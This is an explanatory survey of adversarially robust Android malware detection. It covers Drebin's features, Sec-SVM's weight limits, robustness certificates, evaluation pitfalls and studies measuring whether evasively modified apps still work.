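# Adversarially robust Android malware detection: robust linear classifiers, robust deep networks and what certificates prove

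## How an Android malware detector works and how its robustness is measured

An Android malware detector decides, usually before installation, whether an app is malicious. Analysts once relied mainly on handwritten detection patterns, which work badly on malware that nobody has yet studied. Machine learning replaces those patterns with a classifier, a program that learns from thousands of labelled apps how malicious and benign ones differ. Malware authors can target the classifier by changing an app until it resembles the benign examples, while it still steals data or sends paid messages. A detector is robust to the extent that it still flags the app after such changes.

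Most studies of the problem build on Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), a detector small enough to run on a phone, where it took about ten seconds per app. Drebin uses static analysis, which extracts information from the app file without running the app. This makes it fast, but it misses any code the app downloads or decrypts later.

### From app file to yes/no vector

An Android app is distributed as an APK file, a zip archive containing compiled code, native libraries, images and other resources, metadata and a configuration file. Bhusal and Rastogi (2022) describe these contents in *Adversarial Patterns*, a survey of attacks on Android classifiers and defences against them. Drebin uses two of these files.

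The manifest (AndroidManifest.xml) describes the app's parts and requirements to the operating system. Drebin extracts four sets of features from it: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components (screens, background services and so on) and the intents it responds to. An intent is a message that Android passes between apps or between parts of one app, such as the notice that the phone has finished starting up. The other file, classes.dex, contains the program as bytecode, the compact instructions that Android executes. Drebin extracts four more sets from this file: calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions those calls use, calls that often occur in malware (such as those that read the device's identity number), and every network address in the code.

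Each item becomes a text string, and each distinct string gets a fixed position in a long vector. An app's vector has a 1 at that position if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. Arp and colleagues found roughly 545,000 different strings in their 129,013 apps. Four of the positions in their illustration represent Wi-Fi hardware, telephony hardware, permission to send text messages, and permission to delete packages. A malicious app that texts premium-rate numbers needs telephony hardware and the messaging permission, so its values at these positions are (0, 1, 1, 0).

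Nearly all the other positions are 0 as well, since an app contains only a tiny share of all known strings. The vector also omits the order in which functions call one another, and two apps that use the same functions for different purposes get the same vector. Later detectors mostly shorten the list of strings. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the now common limit of 10,000 features through several years of work in which each detector chooses its features from the training data.

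### Linear classifiers and deep networks

Drebin's own classifier is linear. Training gives every feature *s* a weight $w_s$, and the malware score of an app is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, plus a constant $b$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The detector flags an app if its score reaches a threshold, which is zero here. Arp and colleagues report that in the malware family FakeInstaller the messaging permission contributes 0.84 to the score on average and the telephony hardware 0.57. The app in the example therefore scores 1.41, since the two absent features add nothing whatever their weights. Weights can be negative, so some features count as evidence that an app is benign.

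The weights come from a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

over the training apps $x_i$, with label $y_i = +1$ for malware and $-1$ for benign. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero when an app lies on the correct side of the threshold with at least 1 to spare, and it grows in a straight line as the score moves the wrong way. The term in front keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance.

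A feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts layers of units between the features and the decision. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it on, or passes on zero if the sum is negative. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained such networks on Drebin vectors, with one to four hidden layers of 10 to 300 units. They chose this plain design because a list of yes/no features lacks the spatial or sequential structure that image and language networks exploit. Their networks reached up to 97% accuracy, missing 7.6% of malware and wrongly flagging 2% of benign apps. That is no clear gain over Drebin's linear classifier, which caught 94% of malware at half the false-alarm rate on the same collection, though the two teams split the data differently.

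Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer of an MLP stores a column of learned numbers for each feature and adds up the columns of the features present, just as the linear model adds up single weights. In both models, benign-looking content can cancel malicious evidence that is still in the app.

### The attacker

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal here is evasion, which means getting the detector to judge a malicious app benign. The attacker controls the app but can't change the feature extractor or the trained model. Other attackers might want benign apps flagged, or might tamper with the training data.

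Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the trained model, including its weights, and a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. An attacker with intermediate knowledge knows the features and the learning method, and trains a substitute model on other data. Demontis and colleagues think real attackers are unlikely to obtain the weights, but they test that case because it gives an upper bound on the damage.

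An attacker has to change an app without breaking it or its harmful behavior. Adding a feature is usually safe. An extra permission in the manifest, for example, does not affect what the app already does. Removing features is riskier. The harmful code stops working if it loses a permission it needs, and the names of the app's entry points, the components that Android itself launches, have to stay. Android also checks apps as they run and closes those that break its rules, so a careless deletion in the bytecode can disable the whole program. Many studies therefore consider only additive attacks, which add content and remove nothing. Additions have limits too, because added code that executes must not disturb the code around it.

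Tests therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. The idea comes from image recognition, where a small budget means that each pixel shifts a little and a person sees the same picture. That meaning mostly doesn't apply to malware detection, because a yes/no feature cannot change by 2% and nobody looks at the feature vector. The attacker must instead preserve the app's behaviour, as Grosse and colleagues stress, and an app can behave identically after one added feature or five hundred. The budget therefore represents, at best, the attacker's effort.

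Bhusal and Rastogi trained a linear SVM on 12,000 benign and 550 malicious apps and found that a budget of 12 feature changes was enough to halve its accuracy. With so little malware in the data, evasion could not halve accuracy over the whole collection, so the figure presumably covers only the attacked malware.

That experiment's attack took place in feature space, editing the vector directly without producing an app. A problem-space attack changes the app itself, which must keep working. Turning a feature-space attack into a problem-space one is hard because many apps share one vector and many vectors correspond to no working app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, proved that an evasive app can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under matching constraints, but that such an attack does not guarantee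 an evasive app. A realistic attack must meet four conditions on what it changes and on how the resulting app behaves and looks. Real edits also add supporting features that the attacker did not choose.

The theorem implies that a detector that withstands every feature change in a given set also withstands every real app whose feature vector differs from the original app's by a change in that set. However, a failure in feature space does not prove that a working app exists that exploits it.

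### Training for the worst case

Robust optimisation builds the attacker into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formula that later work on neural networks took up, and Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, state it for malware:

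$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss, and $N(x)$ for all the versions of app $x$ that the attacker may produce, typically every vector within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed version with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on these worst versions low. Malware researchers often attack only the malicious samples because, as Grosse and colleagues remark, an honest developer has no interest in having an app flagged.

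For a linear model the inner problem has an exact answer. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derive the worst change for the hinge loss under any norm, that is, any standard way of measuring the size of a change. Putting their solution back into the loss gives

$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y f(x+\Delta)\big) = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon \|w\|_*\big)$$

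where $\|w\|_*$, the dual norm, is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. The attacker has vanished from the formula and left a penalty on the weights, so training is again a single minimisation. If size means the sum of all absolute changes, the dual norm is simply the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues use the same bound to justify their Sec-SVM, which caps every weight.

This formula is somewhat pessimistic for yes/no features. Its worst case puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, but a feature that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change by ten. The exact loss for ten switches is the sum of the ten largest drops that individual switches can cause, and it is just as easy to compute because the features contribute independently. The link between penalties and attackers predates this literature. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and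 Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, under mild conditions, the ordinary SVM with a norm penalty solves a min-max problem against an adversary whose total disturbance across all training samples is limited.

None of this works for a deep network, whose loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that no closed-form solution of the inner problem is known. Adversarial training therefore approximates the solution. At each step, an attack algorithm searches for a version of the sample with a high loss, and the model trains on the result. Mądry and colleagues used a search that increases the loss in small steps from random starting points. With 100,000 restarts on each of ten images, they kept reaching nearly the same loss, and took this as a sign that the search comes close to the true maximum. They conceded that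 isolated worse points might exist. Their evidence also comes from images, whose pixels vary continuously, whereas a search over yes/no features can only turn each feature on or off.

### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

How reliable a robustness figure is depends on how well the inner problem is solved. Suppose a network trained in this way loses only 5% of its detections to the strongest attack in a test. This result shows only empirical robustness, because a better search might find changes that the tested attack missed. Bostani and colleagues say that adversarial training does not guarantee protection against all adversarial inputs.

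A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the decision on a given sample. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness for deep networks, similarly distinguishes empirical defences, which target existing attacks, from verification, which also covers any future attack. For a linear detector, a certificate takes only simple arithmetic. If a malicious app scores 2.0 above the threshold and no weight exceeds 0.3 in size, six changes can lower the score by at most 1.8, so the app remains flagged whichever six the attacker makes. The certified radius, the number of changes up to which the proof holds, is at least six. According to *SoK*, methods that determine exactly whether a deep network is robust work only at small scale, and methods that need less computation often fail to certify networks that are robust.

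A certificate holds only for one sample and one set of changes. If the set contains six additions, the proof does not cover a seventh addition or a removal.

### Detection rates, false alarms and dates

Clean performance is how well a detector does when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign apps, and the detector flags 900 of the malicious apps and 100 of the benign ones. An attacker then alters the 900 detected malicious apps, and 180 of them pass as benign.

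| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate) | share of malware that the detector flags | 900 of 1,000: 90% |
| False positive rate | share of benign apps that it wrongly flags | 100 of 10,000: 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged apps that are malware | 900 of 1,000: 90% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 90% |
| Attack success rate | share of previously detected malware that escapes after the attack | 180 of 900: 20% |
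| Detection rate under attack | share of all malware still flagged | 720 of 1,000: 72% |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because malware is rare. In Arp and colleagues' data, a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 96% of the time.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every app catches all malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. A defence can likewise seem more robust simply because it flags more apps of every kind, including attacked malware. A fair comparison therefore measures how much malware each detector catches at the same false positive rate. Arp and colleagues set this rate at 1%, arguing that the average American smartphone held only 41 apps in 2012. At that rate, about one such phone in three would show at least one false alarm if the errors were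 independent, and the commercial scanners in their test had false positive rates of 0.3% or below.

The F1 score depends on the share of malware in the test set. A detector that catches 94% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign apps has an F1 of about 0.87 on the mix of apps in Arp and colleagues' data, and would score 0.96 with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps.

A detector's measured detection rate depends on the dates of the apps as well as on the threshold. Arp and colleagues collected their apps between August 2010 and October 2012 and split them at random, with two thirds for training and one third for testing. A random split lets a detector train on apps newer than some of those it is tested on. It also puts samples of each malware family in both sets, which makes detection easier. In their experiments, Drebin had difficulty detecting a family when the training data contained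 no samples of it, and adding ten samples raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent.

A deployed detector classifies only apps newer than its training data, and its accuracy falls as benign apps and malware change, a problem called temporal drift. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, who organised the 2025 *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, describe the decay as rapid and cite it, along with evasion, as a reason detectors need constant retraining. A fair test therefore trains on older apps, tests on newer ones, and fixes the list of features before the test period begins. Herzog and colleagues measured what such a list misses, using a dated collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play. They found that 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. Yet a vocabulary of 10,000 features covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the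 training year and 27% afterwards, which suggests that most of the new strings are too rare to have made the list anyway.

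## Sec-SVM: a linear detector trained for the worst case

Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM (secure SVM) to replace Drebin's classifier without changing the rest of the detector. It uses the same yes/no features and linear score, but its training limits the size of every weight, so an attacker has to make more changes to bring a malicious app's score below the threshold. Sec-SVM has since become a common baseline, and Herzog and colleagues still include it in their 2026 comparison.

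### Why an ordinary SVM relies on a few features

An SVM's weights come from the training apps that are hardest to classify. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives, for each feature $k$,

$$w_k = C\Big(\sum_{\text{malicious } i} \alpha_i x_{ik} \;-\; \sum_{\text{benign } i} \alpha_i x_{ik}\Big)$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is 1 if app $i$ contains feature $k$, and $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of $\alpha_i$ is 0 for an app that is correctly classified and outside the margin, and 1 for an app that incurs a loss. A feature therefore gets a large weight if it occurs in many apps with nonzero $\alpha_i$ from one class and few from the other.

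Few features fit that description. Demontis and colleagues extracted more than a million strings from the Drebin collection and kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps, which hardly affected accuracy. The squared penalty on the weights restrains them a little. If two features always occur together, two weights of 1 incur a penalty of 1 and a single weight of 2 incurs a penalty of 2, so training splits the weight. But if one feature separates a group of apps better than any other, training will give it a large weight, because the training set contains no apps altered to evade the detector. This is sensible for unaltered apps, but Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, name this reliance on a few features as one reason why a handful of changes can be enough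 for evasion.

### A limit on the score loss per change

To measure the problem, Demontis and colleagues divide the fall in an app's score by the number of changes that caused it. If an attacker turns app $x$ into $x'$ by changing $K$ yes/no features, then

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| = \|w\|_\infty$$

where $w_{(1)}, w_{(2)}, \dots$ are the weights ordered from the largest absolute size to the smallest. The attacker can take away at most the $K$ largest weights, and their average cannot exceed the largest one.

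Suppose the absolute weights add up to 1. A single change can move the score by 1 if one feature carries all the weight, but by only 0.0001 if 10,000 features share it equally.

The obvious defence is to keep the largest weight small, and Sec-SVM does so with a box constraint, a lower and an upper limit on each weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

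Without the constraint, this is the ordinary SVM. The problem stays convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Demontis and colleagues train on small random batches of apps, and after each step they move any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. They preferred limits to an extra penalty because limits can differ between groups of features, depending on how an attacker can change those features. In the experiments, however, all features had the same pair of limits.

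The team used cross-validation to choose the limits on positive and negative weights from absolute values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They maximized the detection rate at 1% false positives plus one hundredth of the average detection rate under a simulated white-box attack. They kept that factor small to avoid giving up much clean performance. The chosen limit was tighter for negative weights than for positive ones, which restricts attackers who only add features, since they can lower the score only through negative weights.

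### What the robust-optimisation theorem covers

Each switched feature adds 1 to the l1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. As the previous section showed, training against changes with a limited l1 norm penalizes the largest absolute weight (the l-infinity norm of the weights). Demontis and colleagues therefore cite the work of Xu and colleagues as a theoretical explanation for Sec-SVM's robustness.

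The theorem concerns a particular kind of attacker. For a training set that no linear classifier separates perfectly, Xu and colleagues prove an equivalence whose l1 case reads

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_1\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i-\delta_i)\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_\infty+\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

The disturbance $\delta_i$ applies to training app $i$, and the adversary has one budget $c$ for all the apps together. The worst disturbance raises the total hinge loss by exactly $c\|w\|_\infty$. Whatever the weights, at least one app lies on the wrong side of the threshold. Its hinge loss is already positive, so any further shift of its score in the wrong direction adds fully to the loss, and using the whole budget on this app raises the total by $c\|w\|_\infty$. Splitting the budget cannot raise it more, because each part raises its app's loss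 by at most that part times the largest absolute weight.

With 30,000 training apps and $c = 30$, this adversary could make thirty changes in total, perhaps all to one app. Malware authors face no such shared limit. If every app has its own budget $\varepsilon$, the penalty moves inside each app's hinge term, as in Maurya and colleagues' formula, and an app with a large enough margin adds nothing to the loss. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative because they allow the worst disturbance of every sample at once. That objection is fair if the disturbances are noise, but in evasion each malware author works on their own app, so the worst case for all malicious apps at once is the realistic case.

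The theorem also requires a symmetric disturbance, in which the opposite of every allowed change is also allowed. Additive attacks do not satisfy this condition. The theorem does permit any further penalty on the weights, so Sec-SVM can keep its squared penalty. Demontis and colleagues call their box constraint "essentially equivalent" to an additional l-infinity penalty. This holds when the upper and lower limits are the same size, since each limit then corresponds to some penalty strength. The data determine that strength, however, so the designer does not choose how many changes the training defends against. The theorem justifies capping the weights, but a guarantee for an individual app has to come from the bound on score loss.

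### Secure weights and sparse weights

The same theorem implies that the best penalty depends on what the attacker can do:

| What the attacker's budget limits | Matching penalty on the weights | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (l1) | Largest absolute weight (l-infinity) | Many weights of similar size |
| Euclidean length of the change (l2) | Euclidean length of the weights (l2) | Many weights of varying size |
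| Largest single change (l-infinity) | Sum of absolute weights (l1) | Few weights, the rest exactly zero |

A detector with few non-zero weights takes less memory, runs faster and gives explanations that are easier to read, which are advantages on a phone. It is also the easiest to evade with a few changes. Capping the weights makes evasion harder because training then has to draw on many features, including redundant ones.

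Demontis, Russu and colleagues measured this trade-off on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). They argue that only attacks with few changes make sense in these applications. For each problem, they drew 1,000 samples, trained on half and tested on the other half, and repeated the procedure five times. The SVM with the l-infinity penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. A mixture of the l1 and l-infinity penalties gave reasonable security with much sparser weights.

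On the PDF files, the mixed penalty beat the standard SVM under attack even though its weights were less even overall than the standard SVM's. The simulated attacker could only add content, but the measure of evenness also counts weights that such an attacker cannot exploit. Sec-SVM's unequal weight limits likewise reflect that a feature's weight affects robustness only if the attacker can change the feature in the harmful direction.

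### The bound as a certificate

The bound on score loss becomes a certificate once an app's score is known. A score of exactly 0 still counts as malware, so evading the detector takes at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_\infty} \right\rfloor + 1$$

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Demontis and colleagues report the average largest weight for three linear detectors. Besides the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, they trained an MCS-SVM (for multiple classifier system), an earlier way of evening out the weights. It averages 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and half of the features. The average is itself a linear classifier, and the averaging dilutes extreme weights because about half of the 50 models never use a given feature.

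For an app that scores 3.0, the bound gives:

| Detector | Largest weight, on average | Changes the app certainly survives | Fewest changes that could evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | about 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| MCS-SVM | about 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |

Six changes could bring the app's Sec-SVM score to exactly 0, and the detector would still flag it.

The table gives every detector the same starting score, which favours Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM has no weight above 0.5, so an app needs at least six malicious features to reach 3.0 (if the constant $b$ is zero), and an app that scores 3.0 under the SVM may well score less under Sec-SVM. Only the ratio of score to largest weight matters, since multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten would change no decision. The weights are averages over ten training runs, so a certificate for a deployed detector must use that detector's own largest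 weight. If its threshold is not 0, the calculation must start from the distance between the score and the threshold.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic, because it assumes that each change exploits the largest weight. Suppose a training run ended with an upper limit of 0.5. The lower limit would then be −0.1, the only candidate smaller in magnitude, and an app scoring 3.0 would still be detected after thirty additions. The table's figure of six changes would apply only if the attacker could also remove features.

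### The 2017 experiment

Demontis and colleagues used the Drebin collection, with 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, about 1,300 of which would have been malicious. They gave another 30,000 to the simulated attackers who did not know the trained model, and tested on the remaining apps, almost 67,000.

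Without an attack, the MCS-SVM performed best, detecting more than 96% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary SVM came next, and Sec-SVM was only slightly worse. Another version of Sec-SVM used only features from the manifest, which an attacker cannot easily remove, but it did clearly worse, and the loss was too large to justify the added protection.

The white-box attacker could add any feature and, in a second setting, also remove features that came from the bytecode. Against a linear detector, this attack finds the lowest score reachable with a given number of permitted changes, so a better search could not have found more evasions in feature space.

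An attacker with full knowledge of the model needed two changes to bring the ordinary SVM's detection rate down to 60% at 1% false positives, and fifteen to bring Sec-SVM's down to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of "about ten times", but by their figures it is 7.5 times. Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more slowly against attackers who trained a substitute model on their own 30,000 apps. Attackers who knew only the features, and tried to make malware statistically similar to benign apps, lowered detection less with the same number of changes.

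The attack added the five features it changed most often against the ordinary SVM, but removed the five it changed most often against Sec-SVM. Nearly all of Sec-SVM's weights have one of two sizes, with the larger size on features typical of malware, so the attack gained most by removing the features most common in malicious apps. Removing features from a real app is riskier than adding them, so counting both kinds of change equally may understate how much harder Sec-SVM is to evade.

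### Commercial obfuscation

Some malware authors will know nothing about the detector and simply disguise their code. Demontis and colleagues tested this case with DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers of legitimate apps use to hinder reverse engineering. The test used about 10,500 altered apps, made by obfuscating about 1,500 malware samples from other collections in seven ways, from renaming classes to encrypting most of the code.

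Every detector caught at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. Sec-SVM and MCS-SVM performed about equally well, while the ordinary SVM and the manifest-only detector typically did worse. Encrypting the app's classes reduced detection the most, but it left the manifest mostly intact. Most of the other techniques left the names of Android's own functions readable, and those names are the part of the code that matters most to Drebin.

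The result is weaker than the number of apps suggests, because some of the malware is also in the Drebin collection, so the detectors may have trained on the original versions. DexGuard is also not designed to evade the classifier, and it encrypts only part of an app. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that encrypting all of an app's code could defeat Drebin, however robust the classifier.

### When malware looks like a benign app

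The attacks that imitated benign apps revealed a more basic limit. After many changes, the altered malware closely resembled benign apps in the share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets, although the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method can separate the two classes with satisfying accuracy once this happens. In that case, the weakness lies in the features, and the paper calls for ones that are harder to manipulate.

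If a malicious app and a benign app have the same feature vector, every classifier must treat them alike, but the evidence that this happens is less direct. Two groups of apps can request the same number of permissions on average but not the same permissions. An attacker who only adds features leaves the original ones in place, so the altered app keeps any feature that benign apps never have. Demontis and colleagues themselves doubt that an attacker could make so many changes without damaging the app or leaving visible traces.

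### Later apps and a 2026 test

Melis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Drebin collection and on a newer one, with 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They used only additive white-box attacks, on 1,000 malicious apps per classifier. On both collections, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the other classifiers when there was no attack, but it was particularly robust under attack. For one app from the FakeInstaller family, the ten features that most influenced Sec-SVM's decision each had a relevance of about 3.4 to 3.5%, while those of a nonlinear SVM ranged from 3.5 to over 10%. An app from another family needed at least 39 additions to evade Sec-SVM and at least 31 to evade the nonlinear SVM.

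The 2017 figures are out of date. They come from tests on apps from 2010 to 2012, with random splits that ignored dates and attacks that changed feature vectors. Herzog and colleagues found that, on apps from 2022 to 2024, a white-box attacker who could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code evaded Sec-SVM every time.

Linear detectors also did badly in *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, July 2026), which compared three models using about 100,000 apps. One model had an Elastic-Net penalty, which mixes the l1 and squared l2 penalties, another used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of badly misclassified training apps, and the third combined the two. A white-box attack that could shift each feature by up to 0.10 cut the F1 score by 68 to 84%. At moderate attack strengths, the Huber model's F1 score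 was 4 to 9% higher than the Elastic-Net model's, and combining the two added little.

The meaning of this collapse depends on the features. The apps come from Prasad and Chandra's *AndroMD Android Malware Dataset* (2025), which has three subsets: counts of suspicious code tokens, yes/no indicators, and permissions from the manifest. But in their abstract, Irawan and Atmajaya describe the inputs only as static features. If the features were yes/no values, the test does not suit them, because no app can have fractional values. Rounding each value to the nearest possible one would undo the attack, so an attacker restricted to possible values could change nothing within this limit.

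An l-infinity limit on the attacker also penalises the evenly spread weights that make Sec-SVM hard to evade. In a linear model with 1,000 weights of 0.05 each, switching one feature lowers the score by 0.05, but shifting all 1,000 by 0.10 can lower it by up to 5, as much as switching a hundred features. The table of penalties shows that the best defence against an attacker limited this way is a sparse model, which is a poor defence against someone who changes a few features completely.

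The test makes more sense for the token counts if they are first scaled to a common range. A small upward shift could then represent a few extra occurrences of a token. But the attacker would still have to adjust all the tokens at once, and every downward shift would mean removing code that the malware may need.

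## Evasion tests on apps that still run

Most of the attacks on Sec-SVM described so far edited a list of features and produced no app. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to evade the same detectors with real apps. One 2026 study went further by measuring whether such apps still work, and another by attacking many more kinds of detector.

### Four conditions

Pierazzi and colleagues define an attack as a sequence of edits $T$ that turns an app $z$ into $T(z)$, and they set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the edits in practice (available transformations). The edited app must behave as the original did, which automated tests can check (preserved semantics). It must look like a genuine app to a person who inspects it (plausibility). The edits must also survive any clean-up that the defender runs before classification, such as deleting redundant code (robustness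 to preprocessing). If an attack fails this last condition, the defender can stop it without changing the classifier.

In the extended journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) list "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to preprocessing. This condition, under either name, and plausibility are both hard to express as rules about feature vectors. A feature-space test can forbid certain changes and limit their number, but it cannot check whether an app looks odd to an analyst.

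### Side-effect features

Code rarely comes alone. A call to a function needs valid inputs, and those may need further classes and functions, each of which can switch on features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. If $\varphi$ is the step that reads features out of an app, $x$ the original vector and $\delta$ the change the attacker wants, the result is

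$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. A linear detector's score then changes by $w\cdot\delta + w\cdot\eta$, and the second term can be positive or negative. An attacker who wants the lowest possible score can only lose by it, because $\delta$ was already the best permitted change. For an attacker who wants to get just below the threshold, side effects may help or hurt.

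The Sec-SVM app from the previous section scored 3.0 and withstood thirty added features because no negative weight was larger than 0.1 in size. If each piece of added code brings ten new features, seven with a weight of −0.1 and three with +0.1, one piece lowers the score by 0.4, so eight pieces are enough to evade detection. The certificate is still correct, since eight pieces add eighty features, but the thirty additions it covers amount to only three pieces of code.

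Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasive app must exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can set every feature to any value without changing the others. Attackers can seldom do this with an app's features, though they can with the pixels of a digital image.

### The attack on Drebin and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack copies working pieces of code from benign apps into the malicious one, where the copied code never runs. This white-box attack only adds content, and it has no fixed limit on the number of features it can add. The collection held 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They split it at random, because a split by date would have mixed the effects of evasion with those of temporal drift. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 when the apps were unmodified.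 They attribute part of Sec-SVM's weaker clean performance to their training procedure, which converged less well than the standard one.

They attacked every detected app at two strengths. The weaker attack only had to move the app's score across the detection threshold, while the stronger one had to move it to a level typical of benign apps.

| Detector and attack | Detected apps | Edits completed without software errors | Evasion among completed apps |
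|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weaker | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| SVM, stronger | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, weaker | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, stronger | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes every app on which the editing software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs that a better program would avoid, and they may be right. If the failures are counted as detections, the success rate is between 73% and 90%.

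Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, over fifty on average, but this did little to hinder the attacker. Editing took less than 100 seconds for most apps, and the vast majority of edited apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps on measures such as size. The apps made to evade Sec-SVM looked much like those made to evade the SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes, as Demontis and colleagues did, overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gives.

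The evidence that the modified apps still worked is weaker. The team installed and started them on an emulator, a simulated phone. This catches apps that crash at once, but not apps that start normally and no longer do their harmful work.

### How many modified apps still work

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, tested whether modified apps still work. They ran each original app and its modified version for four minutes on the same model of phone, and compared their errors and calls to Android functions. A modified app passed if it had no fatal errors, ran none of the inserted code, and made every call that the original had made.

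They applied the test to their own attack and to three earlier ones: the transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023). The ADE program produced no working output on their apps, so they used apps its creators had published.

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
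| Pierazzi and colleagues, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Using Pierazzi and colleagues' software as released, Scano and colleagues could build 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and all four crashed. They traced the failures to faults in the software and fixed two of them. With the repaired version, they report 32 working apps in their table but 38 in their text. Pierazzi and colleagues had tested on an emulator and on different apps, which may explain some of the disagreement, but hardly all of it.

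The test can err in both directions. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that also broke when the team unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged, and in the other two the monitoring software could not record all the calls. The test could also miss failures, because four minutes is short for malware that waits before it acts. With 50 apps, a measured share of 92% is compatible with a true share between about 81% and 97%.

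Evasion rates fall when broken apps no longer count as successes. In the black-box test, attackers could query the detector 40 times per app. The detectors were Drebin, Sec-SVM, APIGraph (which groups functions with similar purposes) and MaMaDroid (which models the order of calls). On 100 detected apps from 2018, AdvDroidZero evaded the four detectors at rates of 70 to 93%. Scano and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of modified apps that still worked and got 40 to 53%. The same adjustment lowered DroidBreaker's rates from 94 to 100% to 86 to 92%. On apps from 2020 to 2022, the adjusted rates were 78 to 88% for DroidBreaker and 17 to 19% for AdvDroidZero, with MaMaDroid left out because it detected malware poorly. The adjustment assumes that an app that evades detection is as likely to work as any other, which may be optimistic if apps that need more edits break more often.

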